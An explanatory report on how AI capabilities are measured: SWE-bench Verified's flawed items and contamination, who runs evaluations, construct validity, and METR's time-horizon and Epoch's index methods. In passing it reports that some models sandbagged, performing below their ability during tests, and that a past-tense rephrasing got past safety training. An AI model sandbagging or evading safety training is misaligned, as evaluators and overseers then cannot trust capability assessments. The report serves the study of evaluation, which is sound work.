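# Monitoring new AI capabilities: shared measurement and the missing evidence on model limits

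## What capability monitoring is and who does it

Capability monitoring is the repeated measurement of what artificial intelligence (AI) models can do and where they still fail. It covers general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots and coding assistants, which learn from vast amounts of text and other data. Developers do not program each ability into a model and cannot always predict what training will produce, so someone has to test each new model. AI companies use the results to choose safeguards before a release. In July 2026 OpenAI opened its GPT-5.6 model to the public only after a preview limited to "trusted partners". The US government had asked for that limit to allow for capability assessments, as Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks reported in *AISN #77* (2026), an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter.

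Capability monitoring means testing AI models repeatedly and comparing the scores between models and over time. The UK government's AI Security Institute, for example, measures how well models perform on cyber tasks. It found that recent open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, do about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the lag was six to ten months. Detecting a change like this requires results for many models, old and new, under conditions that stay the same or change in a recorded way.

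Models now change faster than most reporting cycles. In February, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, listed things most experts agreed models could not do, including mathematics that requires novel insight. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 (OpenAI, "Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding", October 2026). The survey's team had begun issuing shorter Key Updates in 2025 because the field was moving too quickly for one annual edition (PR Newswire, *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, 2025). In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation RAND go further. They recommend tracking several indicators in real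 time because they think annual assessments would come too late if transformative capabilities arrive in the late 2020s.

### The basic terms, in one example

A capability is what a model can do under stated conditions, as distinct from what it tends to do. A model may be able to write malicious software, for instance, and still refuse nearly every request for it. Fixing software faults is a good example of a capability because companies have measured it for years, and there are lessons in how the measurement has gone wrong.

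An evaluation is a set of tasks, with scoring rules, that testers give a model to measure something about it. The best-known evaluation for software repair is SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in August 2024. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented it as part of the company's effort to track and forecast how far models can act on their own. It has 500 items, each a single task or question. Each item comes from a problem that was reported and later fixed in one of 12 public software projects written in Python.

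OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how an item works. The model receives the text of the problem report and the project's code from before the repair, then changes the code. The testers then run two sets of checks that the model has not seen. One set fails on the old code and passes if the fault is gone, and the other tests whether the change has broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every check passes.

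The score is therefore a count of passed items. People want to know how good the model is at repairing software, but nobody can observe that directly. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) calls such a hidden attribute a construct, a term from psychology. Construct validity is the degree to which an evaluation measures the construct it is meant to measure.

OpenAI's own audit showed how poorly a benchmark score can reflect the ability it is meant to measure. The company took 138 items that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs and had at least six experienced engineers review each one. They found material flaws in 59.4% of the items. In one item, from a project called pylint, the hidden checks look for a function named `get_annotation`, which the problem report never mentions, so a sound repair that uses another name fails. Other items check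 for features that the report never requested. OpenAI also found contamination, meaning that the models' training data had included items or their solutions. All the leading models it tested could reproduce the original repair, or verbatim details of the problem text, for some items. In February 2026 the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same.

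Even a sound test item gives different results under different conditions. Elicitation means adjusting prompts, tools and settings so that a model shows the ability being tested. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools and lets it act in steps. *SWE-bench Verified*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, documents both for the organisation's own runs. Its scaffold is a simple loop in which the model takes an action, such as running a command or editing a file, sees the result and acts again, until it finishes or uses up its text allowance. The prompt tells the model not to alter the checks. The software blocks network access and deletes the project's later history, where the model could otherwise look up the human repair. In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded the scaffold, the environments and the text limits, then retested key models. The same models scored significantly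 higher. The default graph on Epoch AI's site now leaves out the older runs, because combining the two series would show progress that came partly from the changes in testing.

A test is saturated when leading models score so high that it no longer separates them. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving AI-written code, reports that in September 2026 the top score on SWE-bench Verified was 97.00% and the third-best model scored 96.20%, a difference of four items out of 500. The testing site vals.ai, which published the scores, has archived the benchmark as saturated.

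Those scores are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's audit. OpenAI considered the flawed items, about 82 or 16% of the whole set, extremely difficult or impossible for any model or human to solve. A model at 97% fails only 15 items, so unless vals.ai repaired the checks, it must be passing at least 67 of the flawed ones. It may have become good at guessing what hidden checks require, or it may have seen the answers, and the score alone doesn't show which.

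### Who measures, and what each can see

Developers know the most about their models, including what data went into them, what safety problems came up during development and how they did on internal tests. Leading companies also have internal systems more capable than anything the public can use, as Bengio and colleagues point out. Much of this information stays private, in part for legitimate reasons such as security and intellectual property. Developers have an interest in good figures for their products, but their work can still be useful. For example, the most detailed account of SWE-bench Verified's faults came from the company that built it. That work took 64 runs per item and six engineers to review each failure, which an outsider would have struggled to pay for.

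A third-party evaluator is an organisation that tests a model but is neither its developer nor owned by its developer. METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is known for measuring how long a task AI agents can complete. Apollo Research, a British firm, is known for testing whether models deceive or scheme. Evaluators can always test a released model as any customer would, but they need the developer's consent for access to early versions, internal records and models without their safeguards. The closest arrangement, in which an embedded evaluator works inside the company, also requires consent.

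Government institutes have more standing than private evaluators, but not always more power. The UK's AI Security Institute was set up in November 2023, and much of its work centers on testing models before release. It has no legal power to compel companies to share them, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri note in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). This weakness showed in September 2026, when the White House asked leading companies to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had completed their own reviews. Access returned after 17 days. The institute's influence is more secure in testing software, because several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, its free tool. Epoch AI runs its SWE-bench tests on it. Ten other countries have set up similar institutes, and an international network connects institutes of this kind.

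The US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which appears to have a new name. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) lists a "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence" among its partners. That name would fit the federal government's recent switch from "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence", which Terrill described in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (2026). The US government can evidently get companies to hold back a model while it is assessed. It is harder for outsiders to learn what the assessment involves, because the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier capabilities in August 2026 but did not publish it, as Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks reported in *AISN #79* (2026).

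Trackers work mostly from outside the AI companies. Epoch AI runs some benchmarks itself and collects data on the wider industry, including prices and the number of AI agents. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, also announced an initiative to audit benchmarks. Artificial Analysis, a commercial tester, publishes a leaderboard and an Intelligence Index. Researchers now treat these as reference data; *One Capability or Many?* (2026) cites a snapshot from July 2026. Trackers can test many companies' models with one procedure and publish that procedure in full, so they are well suited to maintaining long series of results. But they generally start testing a model only once it is available to outsiders, and by then the company may have been using it internally for months.

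Academics contribute most by testing whether benchmarks measure what they are meant to. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared how the benchmarks ranked them. If reasoning and knowledge were separate abilities and the benchmarks measured them well, two reasoning benchmarks should agree with each other more than either agrees with a knowledge benchmark, but often they did not.

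On SWE-bench Verified, *BenchChecker* (2026) removed the items it classed as contaminated and recalculated the scores of the ten leading submissions. Their overall success rates fell by up to 11.8% in relative terms, and by more than 20% on repairs that take one to four hours. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) found that many items could have leaked but confirmed fewer cases. It also cautions that a difference between familiar and unfamiliar items may reflect how clearly people wrote the problem reports. Such checks require results for each item, not just a published total.

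### The evaluation gap

Even a score that all these bodies agreed on could mislead. Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the problem that test results before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the world. They attribute the gap partly to tests that don't measure what they are meant to measure, such as multiple-choice questions that a model can answer by shortcuts, and partly to real use, which is too varied for any set of test items to cover. One group of researchers got past safety training just by putting harmful requests in the past tense.

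The evidence they gather is uneven. In one study, language models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the original models. In another, medical models with strong scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers in a set of more than 300,000 real interactions. Both findings matter for safety, but the first is mainly about what models tend to do and provides little evidence about whether capability tests work.

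The software studies are more directly relevant to capability. In one, an AI agent wrote working code, but people had to put significant effort into its documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it. SWE-bench Verified would have counted such code as a success because it tests only whether the program behaves correctly. In another study, experienced programmers believed AI was speeding them up, but it slowed them by 19% on complex tasks.

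That last figure describes the tools of early 2025 and is no longer a good guide to present ones. Newer research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, reported in MIT Sloan's "AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?" (September 2026), found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. The tools clearly help, but most of the extra code had not turned into finished products, and tests of coding skill don't measure that gap.

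Another figure in the survey went out of date even faster. The survey put the best models at a 50% success rate on software tasks that take a person just over two hours. "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to ..." (METR, November 2026) reports up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. The task sets differ, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the old limit no longer holds. The gap remains, because the 27-hour figure applies to tasks with checkable answers, and much paid work has none.

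Tests can also make a model look weaker than it is. Faulty items reject correct repairs, and a poor scaffold holds a good model back, as Epoch AI's upgrade showed. FAR.AI's *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a July meeting of nearly 200 researchers and officials, mentions evaluations that use a fraction of the computing power models get in deployment. In experiments, some models have performed below their ability during testing, a pattern known as sandbagging. A failure is therefore weaker evidence than a success, because a model that repairs a fault without having seen the answer has shown that it can, while one that fails might succeed under other conditions. For this reason, Bengio and colleagues consider it hard to prove with high confidence that a system lacks a dangerous ability.

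Developers, outside evaluators and governments have no widely accepted list of capabilities from which to design tracking that they all rely on. Sarma and colleagues also observe that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years. Evidence on the limits of models is missing too. A total score doesn't show whether the model, the scaffold or a bad test caused a failed item, and few public records show how models fail in ordinary use. Evaluators and developers also have difficulty agreeing on measurements because the companies hold most of the data and each has its own reasons for keeping it private.

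## Defining a capability so that it can be measured

A shared list of capabilities would be of little use if evaluators understood its entries differently. "Can carry out a research project" might mean producing a new result, reproducing an old one or helping a laboratory finish work it has already begun. OpenAI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture was a new result. But the question came from mathematicians, so the proof is no evidence that a model can find a question worth asking, which is also part of research. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, lists as an open research problem that claims about what a model can do often don't match what the benchmark measured.

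### From a broad concept to a score

Political scientists had similar trouble with words such as "democracy". In 2001 Robert Adcock and David Collier proposed four levels that lead from such a word to a measurement. *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues, 2024), from Microsoft Research, adapted these levels for AI. The first level is the background concept, which is everything people mean by the word. The second is the systematised concept, one explicit definition that links the ability to something observable. The third is the measuring instrument, which consists of the tasks, instructions and scoring rules that put the definition into practice. The fourth is the measurements, which are the scores the instrument produces.

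Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) write in *Position* that AI researchers often appear to go straight from a broad concept to a measurement instrument. The definition then exists only in the choice of tasks and the scoring code, where few people outside machine learning can examine or dispute it. For example, MATH and FrontierMath both count as tests of mathematical reasoning, but MATH was designed with problem-solving in mind, while FrontierMath grew out of an interest in what AI might contribute to mathematical research.

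For a research project, the background concept includes finding a question, reading earlier work, designing and running experiments, judging whether the results are sound, and writing them up. It also includes working within decisions colleagues have already made.

Two evaluators can reasonably define research ability in different ways. *ResearchClawBench* (2026) defines it as re-discovering the results of a target paper from start to finish. *ARE-bench* (2026) tests whether an agent can complete one step of a project already under way, working among unfinished files, outdated versions and failed attempts while respecting earlier decisions. An agent that works well alone but ignores instructions could do well at re-discovery and badly in someone else's project.

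The benchmarks also differ in how they score work. ResearchClawBench uses detailed rubrics, while ARE-bench uses yes-or-no checklists. ARE-bench has 75 tasks drawn from the projects of recruited researchers, with 1,173 checklist items in total, or about 16 per task.

Even evaluators who share a definition and a set of tasks can report very different scores. Suppose a project has seven stages and an agent gets each one right 80% of the time, independently. An evaluator who averages over the stages reports 80%, while one who counts only projects without a failed stage reports 21% (0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21). Agents have shown this pattern on EXP-Bench, a 2025 benchmark built from published papers. They rarely completed a working experiment even when they could handle its parts, as *ResearchFlow-Eval* (2026) notes in a survey of such tests. The survey also lists benchmarks that score reproduction, gains on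 a numerical target or the final report. A summary table could label them all "research" and hide these differences from readers.

Chouldechova and colleagues write every measurement task in the form "measure the [amount] of a [concept] in [instances] from a [population]" and want evaluators to define all four parts, not only the concept. For research, the amount could be the average success rate or the share of projects that succeed at least once in five attempts. An instance could be a final report alone, or the report with its code and records. The population could be published papers, which mostly report projects that succeeded, or every project a laboratory started.

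The framework's example is a company that wants to know how often its search engine produces stereotypes in typical use. If the company samples outputs from sessions in which testers tried to provoke stereotypes, it will vastly overestimate the rate. The framework helps locate such errors, but it doesn't help anyone decide what to measure or what to do about the result.

In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the articles defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. These percentages are rough because reviewers who coded the same articles agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). The sample ends in 2024 and leaves out benchmarks companies released without peer review, so it may not represent the tests developers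 rely on now.

### Checking that the test measures the ability

Even when a capability is clearly defined, a test may not measure it. Evaluators can check by examining the test's content and how well its results agree with other measures and predict outcomes.

A test has content validity if its items cover what the definition covers. One of the two failures that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes is construct underrepresentation, in which the test covers only part of the ability. A research benchmark of tidy, self-contained tasks has this fault if the definition includes working in a real laboratory's files. *ARE-bench* warns that scores on such tasks can overestimate agents and hide differences between them. Bean and colleagues give the simpler example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The exam uses numbers that are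 easy to work with by hand, so a good score would not predict performance on larger ones.

The other fault is construct-irrelevant variance, where scores depend on something outside the definition. Bean and colleagues found that about a fifth of the benchmarks they reviewed require answers in a particular format, which can itself be hard for a model. They suggest testing formatting separately and allowing retries. The best protection against both faults is to have people who know the subject read the test items. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends this where possible. It also warns that automatic grading pushes evaluators towards testing abilities that a machine can easily score.

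Scores on a test should also agree with scores on tests of the same or similar abilities (convergent validity), and agree less with scores on tests of different abilities (discriminant validity). The reasoning benchmarks that Desai and colleagues compared often failed these checks. Wallach and colleagues cite another failure, in which some mathematics scores correlated with how often particular numbers appeared in a model's training data.

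When two tests disagree, evaluators should first check whether the tests define the capability the same way. If the definitions match, at least one test is probably faulty. If they differ, both results may be right, as could happen if ResearchClawBench and ARE-bench ranked the same agents in different orders. Agreement doesn't prove that both tests are sound, because two benchmarks built from the same leaked papers would also agree.

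Predictive validity is the hardest to check because it requires data from outside the test. For research agents, an evaluator could ask whether high scorers produce work that scientists still use six months later. The test fails this check if scores rise but the outcome doesn't improve. Some abilities also lack a trusted test to compare with. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) leaves out this comparison because no validated standard exists for the properties it covers, such as situational awareness, a model's knowledge of its own circumstances.

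A test that fails a check can still be useful. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) treat validity as depending on the claim as well as the test, and ask for stronger evidence the further the claim is from what the evaluator measured. Suppose a model correctly answers 15 of 20 questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is reasonable evidence that it can solve textbook linear algebra problems, but weak evidence that it reasons like a human expert, because human reasoning also takes common sense and adaptability. Similarly, if a research benchmark doesn't predict what happens in laboratories, the evaluator can still report how many papers of a certain kind an agent re-discovers. Only about half of the articles in Bean and colleagues' review offered any evidence that their benchmark was valid.

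### General abilities and steps towards harm

An evaluator can define a capability as a general ability, such as biological reasoning, or as a step in a scenario, such as helping a novice with a laboratory procedure needed for a weapon. The scenario comes from a risk model, which describes how harm could occur. Evaluators have the same choice when measuring useful work, where the step might be one that a company wants to automate.

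The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes how members of this industry body make the choice for severe risks. In a relative assessment, the developer compares a new model's benchmark scores with those of a model it has already judged safe enough to release. A bottleneck assessment tests whether the model has a skill that experts think attackers need but lack. In a threat simulation, which is a form of uplift study, people act out a large part of the scenario with and without the model, and the evaluators compare success rates.

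The main argument for tying tests to risk models is that the results have to inform a decision. A developer can't tell from a biology score of 70% which safeguards to apply, and the Forum acknowledges that benchmarks often connect only indirectly to real-world risk. A developer can use a scenario to help decide where to set a threshold. If novices using the model still perform well below expert level on the key technical tasks, the developer can take this as evidence that the bottleneck remains. This inference assumes that people below expert level could not do serious damage.

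But a test built on a risk model will repeat that model's mistakes. The Forum gives the example of thinking up new biological threats, which experts regard as a bottleneck. An AI model could fail a test of that skill and still help an attacker in ways nobody tested. Evaluators who test AI models one at a time can also miss what an attacker could do by combining two with complementary strengths. Threat simulations don't require evaluators to guess the bottleneck, but they need participants, time and safe substitutes for dangerous steps. General benchmarks need fewer resources, and they may detect a jump in ability that a specialised test misses.

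Evaluators need both kinds of definition. Measuring general abilities is better for following many models over years and deciding where to look more closely, while scenario tests are better for choosing safeguards. The Forum describes a similar progression, in which developers turn to bottleneck tests and then simulations when comparisons that take fewer resources cannot rule out a dangerous capability. It adds that developers often run different tests in parallel.

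Scenario definitions can be vague too. An earlier version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the safety framework of Claude's developer Anthropic, set a threshold for AI research and development that a model would reach by either fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company or dramatically accelerating the effective scaling of its models. A model might meet the first condition without the second if, for example, experiments had to wait for computing power. The policy also gave no number for "dramatically". A later version referred to AI doubling the rate of progress, but readers pointed out that the language could still be clearer, and Anthropic revised the definition in April 2026.

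### What a failed test can establish

Developers often use tests to support the claim that a model cannot do something dangerous. To avoid running the dangerous task itself, they use a proxy task, which is a safer or simpler substitute. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists the assumptions needed to conclude that a model lacks an ability because it failed the proxy task, and argues that developers should have to state and justify them.

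One assumption is that the evaluators elicited the model's best performance. Chance also affects the result. If a model fails all 20 of its attempts at a task, and the attempts are independent, its true success rate could still be as high as about 14% at 95% confidence. At that rate, someone who could try 100 times would almost certainly succeed at least once. Bean and colleagues cite an experiment with repeated trials in which the highest scores came from improbable outputs, so the models could do the tasks but were unlikely to succeed in any one run.

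The next assumption is that success at the proxy is necessary for success at the real task. Suppose an evaluator asks a model to find a new software flaw, as a test of whether it can steal data. A model that fails might still get in with a stolen password, so its failure doesn't rule out theft. Passing wouldn't prove that the model could steal the data either, because theft may take more than finding a flaw. The last assumption is that the evaluators have thought of all the relevant ways to cause harm. Barnett and Thiergart think these assumptions may be justifiable for misuse by people, if the evaluators understand the possible routes to harm as well as an attacker would. They see no clear way to justify them for an AI system acting on its own, because it might find routes that humans have not considered.

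They would halt development where developers cannot justify the assumptions. They say many assumptions cannot currently be well justified, so a strict rule could stop a great deal of work. A government could reject that rule and still require the declaration, which takes little effort and helps outsiders see where an argument is weak. However, the declaration could become a formality. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) proposes that an assessor examine the evidence for each important claim against standards set, where feasible, before testing. If the evidence has several credible readings, the assessor should ask whether the same action is justified under each. For example, a model might fail a test because it lacks the ability or because the elicitation was poor, and some safeguards would be sensible in either case.

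### A definition to sign before testing

A developer and an evaluator can settle most of these points on one page. The International Network's guide calls for the purpose, a precise definition, exclusions and separate treatment of sub-abilities. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) adds the exact identity of the system, its operating conditions and a distinction between the quality of interest and the metric used as a proxy for it. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) argues that what counts as capability depends on the measuring operations and scales people choose, which is another reason to record them. The detailed elicitation procedure and the format of the final report can go in separate documents.

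Before signing, both sides should score the same few sample outputs independently. If their scores differ, the definition or the scoring rule needs more work. The entries below are an invented example for research ability.

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose and decision | Decide whether the model needs the safeguards for systems that could speed up AI research |
| Claim | The model can take a machine-learning project from a given question to a reproducible result |
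| Kind of definition | A step in a scenario of faster AI development; the score is not a measure of general scientific ability |
| Exclusions | Choosing the question; supervising people |
| Sub-abilities, scored separately | Experimental design, coding, analysis, judging soundness |
| System and conditions | Model version, safeguards on or off, scaffold, tools, computing budget |
| Population and sample | 60 projects drawn at random from all those that five laboratories began in the past year, including abandoned ones |
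| Scoring rule and amount | A project passes only if every required result is correct; report the average pass rate and the share of projects passed at least once in five attempts |
| Human baseline | Researchers with two years' experience, 40 hours per project, same tools except the model |
| Evidence of validity | Expert review of items; comparison with another research test; follow-up on whether laboratories use the work |
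| Assumptions | The sample resembles the developer's own research; elicitation was adequate; a model that fails here could not speed up research by another route |
| Meaning of results | Scores that would support the claim, scores that would count against it, and the range both sides will treat as undecided |
| Expiry | Six months, or earlier if better tools or elicitation methods appear |

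## Choosing a scale that lasts as models improve

A test definition that expires after six months is little help in measuring how far models have come in five years. Raw benchmark scores aren't enough either. A new test on which every model scores near zero is as poor at distinguishing them as a saturated one. Between those extremes, a score depends on the mix of easy and hard items. Going from 40% to 50% may take less improvement if many items are just beyond the model's current ability than if few are.

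When a harder test replaces a saturated one, old and new scores can't be compared directly, because 60% on the new test may be a better result than 90% on the old one. Replacing tests also makes forecasting difficult. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* points out that nobody could predict benchmark scores for the AI of 2027 or 2035 before anyone had built benchmarks hard enough to challenge it.

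A lasting scale has to place easy and hard tests on a common measure of difficulty. METR measures how long each task takes a skilled person. Epoch AI estimates each benchmark's difficulty from models' scores on it.

### Measuring in human time

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person needs. It doesn't measure how long the model works, and models are usually much faster than people on tasks they can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks that a computer can mark. Of these, 66 are single steps that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. Another 97 come from HCAST, a set of software, machine-learning, cybersecurity and reasoning tasks that take a person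 from one minute to about 30 hours. The last seven, from RE-Bench, are research engineering problems rated at eight hours each.

METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt most of the longer tasks. They worked in the same environment as the models and earned bonuses for finishing and for speed. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, which gives less weight to very slow attempts. For example, if two successful attempts take one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. Researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks themselves.

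Each model then attempts each task about eight times, and every attempt counts as a pass or a fail. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the task's length and h is the model's horizon. The slope, β, sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is 50%, so the horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Tasks in a group of similar tasks each get less weight, so one large group cannot dominate the result.

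In an invented example, a model has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length. A four-hour task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so the exponent is 1.2 and the chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^1.2), or about 23%. For an 80% chance, the task must be ln 4 / 0.6, or about 2.3, doublings shorter than the horizon, which is about 12 minutes. If the slope were 1.0, the 50% horizon would still be 60 minutes, but the 80% horizon would be about 23 minutes. A 50% horizon alone therefore doesn't show which short tasks a model can do reliably.

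A model's time horizon doesn't show which tasks of that length it can do. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

The figure also depends on whose working time is used. On problems from METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. METR's task lengths are closer to the contractors' times, so a two-hour task is one that would take a capable newcomer two hours. Kwa and colleagues also applied the method to SWE-bench Verified, whose time estimates assume an engineer who has spent a few hours with the code. On that benchmark, horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 104 days on METR's tasks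 for models from 2024. The researchers think the estimates were too short for the easiest items, which made weak models look weaker and growth look faster.

### How the task set ran out

In the 2025 paper, the horizon doubled about every 212 days across 13 leading models released since 2019, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249 days. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest horizon, at 59 minutes for 50% success and 15 minutes for 80%. Kwa and colleagues were more confident in the growth rate than in any one model's horizon. Tasks that happen to be easy for AI raise every model's horizon, so they affect the trend less.

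People often share METR's chart as a sign that AI may soon replace many knowledge workers, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. That reading depends on how closely the tasks resemble real work. METR had rated its longer tasks on 16 features that make work "messy", such as unclear goals or real-time coordination. Among tasks of the same length, the success rate fell by roughly 8 percentage points for each additional feature. Success rates rose at a similar pace over time on the messier and tidier tasks, which supports the trend, but no task had more than eight of the features. By the same rating, writing a good research paper would have between nine and 15.

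In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The additional long tasks made the estimates for strong models more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. The measured trend also became faster, with time horizons since 2023 doubling every 131 days on the new tasks, compared with every 165 on the old ones. METR's estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Neither model had changed, so part of the faster growth came from the choice of tasks. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) cautions against treating the two versions as independent replications because they share 155 tasks.

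The gain in precision lasted only until stronger models came out. METR put Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at just under 12 hours, with an interval of about 5 to 66 hours. The upper end is more than twice the length of the longest task in the set. The interval is this wide because Opus 4.6 fails few of the tasks, and the set has none over 30 hours to show where its success rate drops. METR calculates the interval by repeatedly drawing random samples of its tasks and refitting the curve. If a sample has few tasks that the model fails, the curve crosses 50% at a task length far beyond the data.

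METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) tried other defensible ways to calculate the same model's horizon.

| Method | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| As published | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Other reasonable curves | As low as about 8 hours |
| Correcting for errors in task times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 hours 11 minutes |
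| Private tasks, with the correction for errors in task times | 5 hours 20 minutes |

METR had human times for only five of the 31 longest tasks, so most of those task lengths are estimates. It thinks 80% of its researchers' estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The longest estimates are the most likely to be too high, which would inflate the time horizons of the best models. The size of the correction is very uncertain, and METR could not rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

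The fitted curve can also give a model a shorter horizon when it does better on easy tasks. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon almost doubled. The real model sometimes fails very easy tasks, and a logistic curve can only allow for that by sloping more gently, which makes it cross 50% later. Removing those failures made the curve steeper. A single slope for all models predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than METR's practice of fitting one for each model.

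In April, Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's chart "might be obsolete soon". In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, METR still expected these tasks to distinguish a much more capable model, but not to support precise comparisons. METR was still developing methods with longer tasks at the time.

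Longer tasks may not solve the problem completely. A commenter on *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* argued that a 16-hour task is basically two eight-hour tasks joined together. METR tries to exclude such tasks, and would count 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. It wants work like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem. But few people can complete very long tasks, and timing them is expensive, so measurements of how long humans take are likely to remain a weakness at the top of the scale.

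### Whether human time tracks difficulty for AI

METR's curve assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption on METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced the straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a curve that can bend but not go down.

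Their curve is close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Within that band, the time a task takes humans is a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. On groups of tasks left out of the fitting, the new curve predicted better than METR's straight-line method on all 12 of their measures.

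This finding changes the estimates for older models more than those for current ones. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, largely from the GPT-4 era, and some of the new estimates for these models fall outside METR's original intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new curves almost coincide. Human time remains a good predictor of difficulty across the whole set, but it has worked less well elsewhere, including on video-understanding tasks and on a broad range of tasks from the wider economy. The relation may not stay straight for tasks longer than a day, so METR will need to check it again for those.

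Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each system's ability directly, without converting it to minutes. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than their own corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a better record of general ability at software tasks than of time horizons in the strict sense. But both analyses rely on the same tasks, and Nguyen and Fithian assume that those tasks represent real work.

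They also found that 83% of the sets of repeated attempts at a task were all passes or all fails. If the attempts had been independent, about 60% would have been. Eight attempts at one task therefore provide much less information than one attempt at each of eight different tasks.

### Measuring without human time

A capability index is one score per model, estimated statistically from its results on many benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates how able the test-takers are and how hard the questions are from the same set of answers. In the ECI the test-takers are AI models, and each benchmark counts as one question. The expected score of model m on benchmark b is:

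score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope, α, is the benchmark's discrimination, or how sharply it separates models of similar ability. This is a two-parameter model because each benchmark has its own difficulty and slope. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applies the same formula to individual mathematics questions. METR's formula is similar, but it bases difficulty on how long tasks take humans, while Epoch AI has to estimate difficulty.

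Two benchmarks can be linked through models tested on both. Suppose each benchmark has a slope of 1. On the old one, model A scores 50% and model B scores 88%, which puts B two units above A. On the new one, B scores 27% and model C scores 73%, which puts C two units above B. C is therefore four units above A, even though the two were never tested on the same benchmark. B is also two units above the old benchmark's difficulty and one unit below the new one's, so the new benchmark is three units harder. In practice, the calculation finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best fit the known scores.

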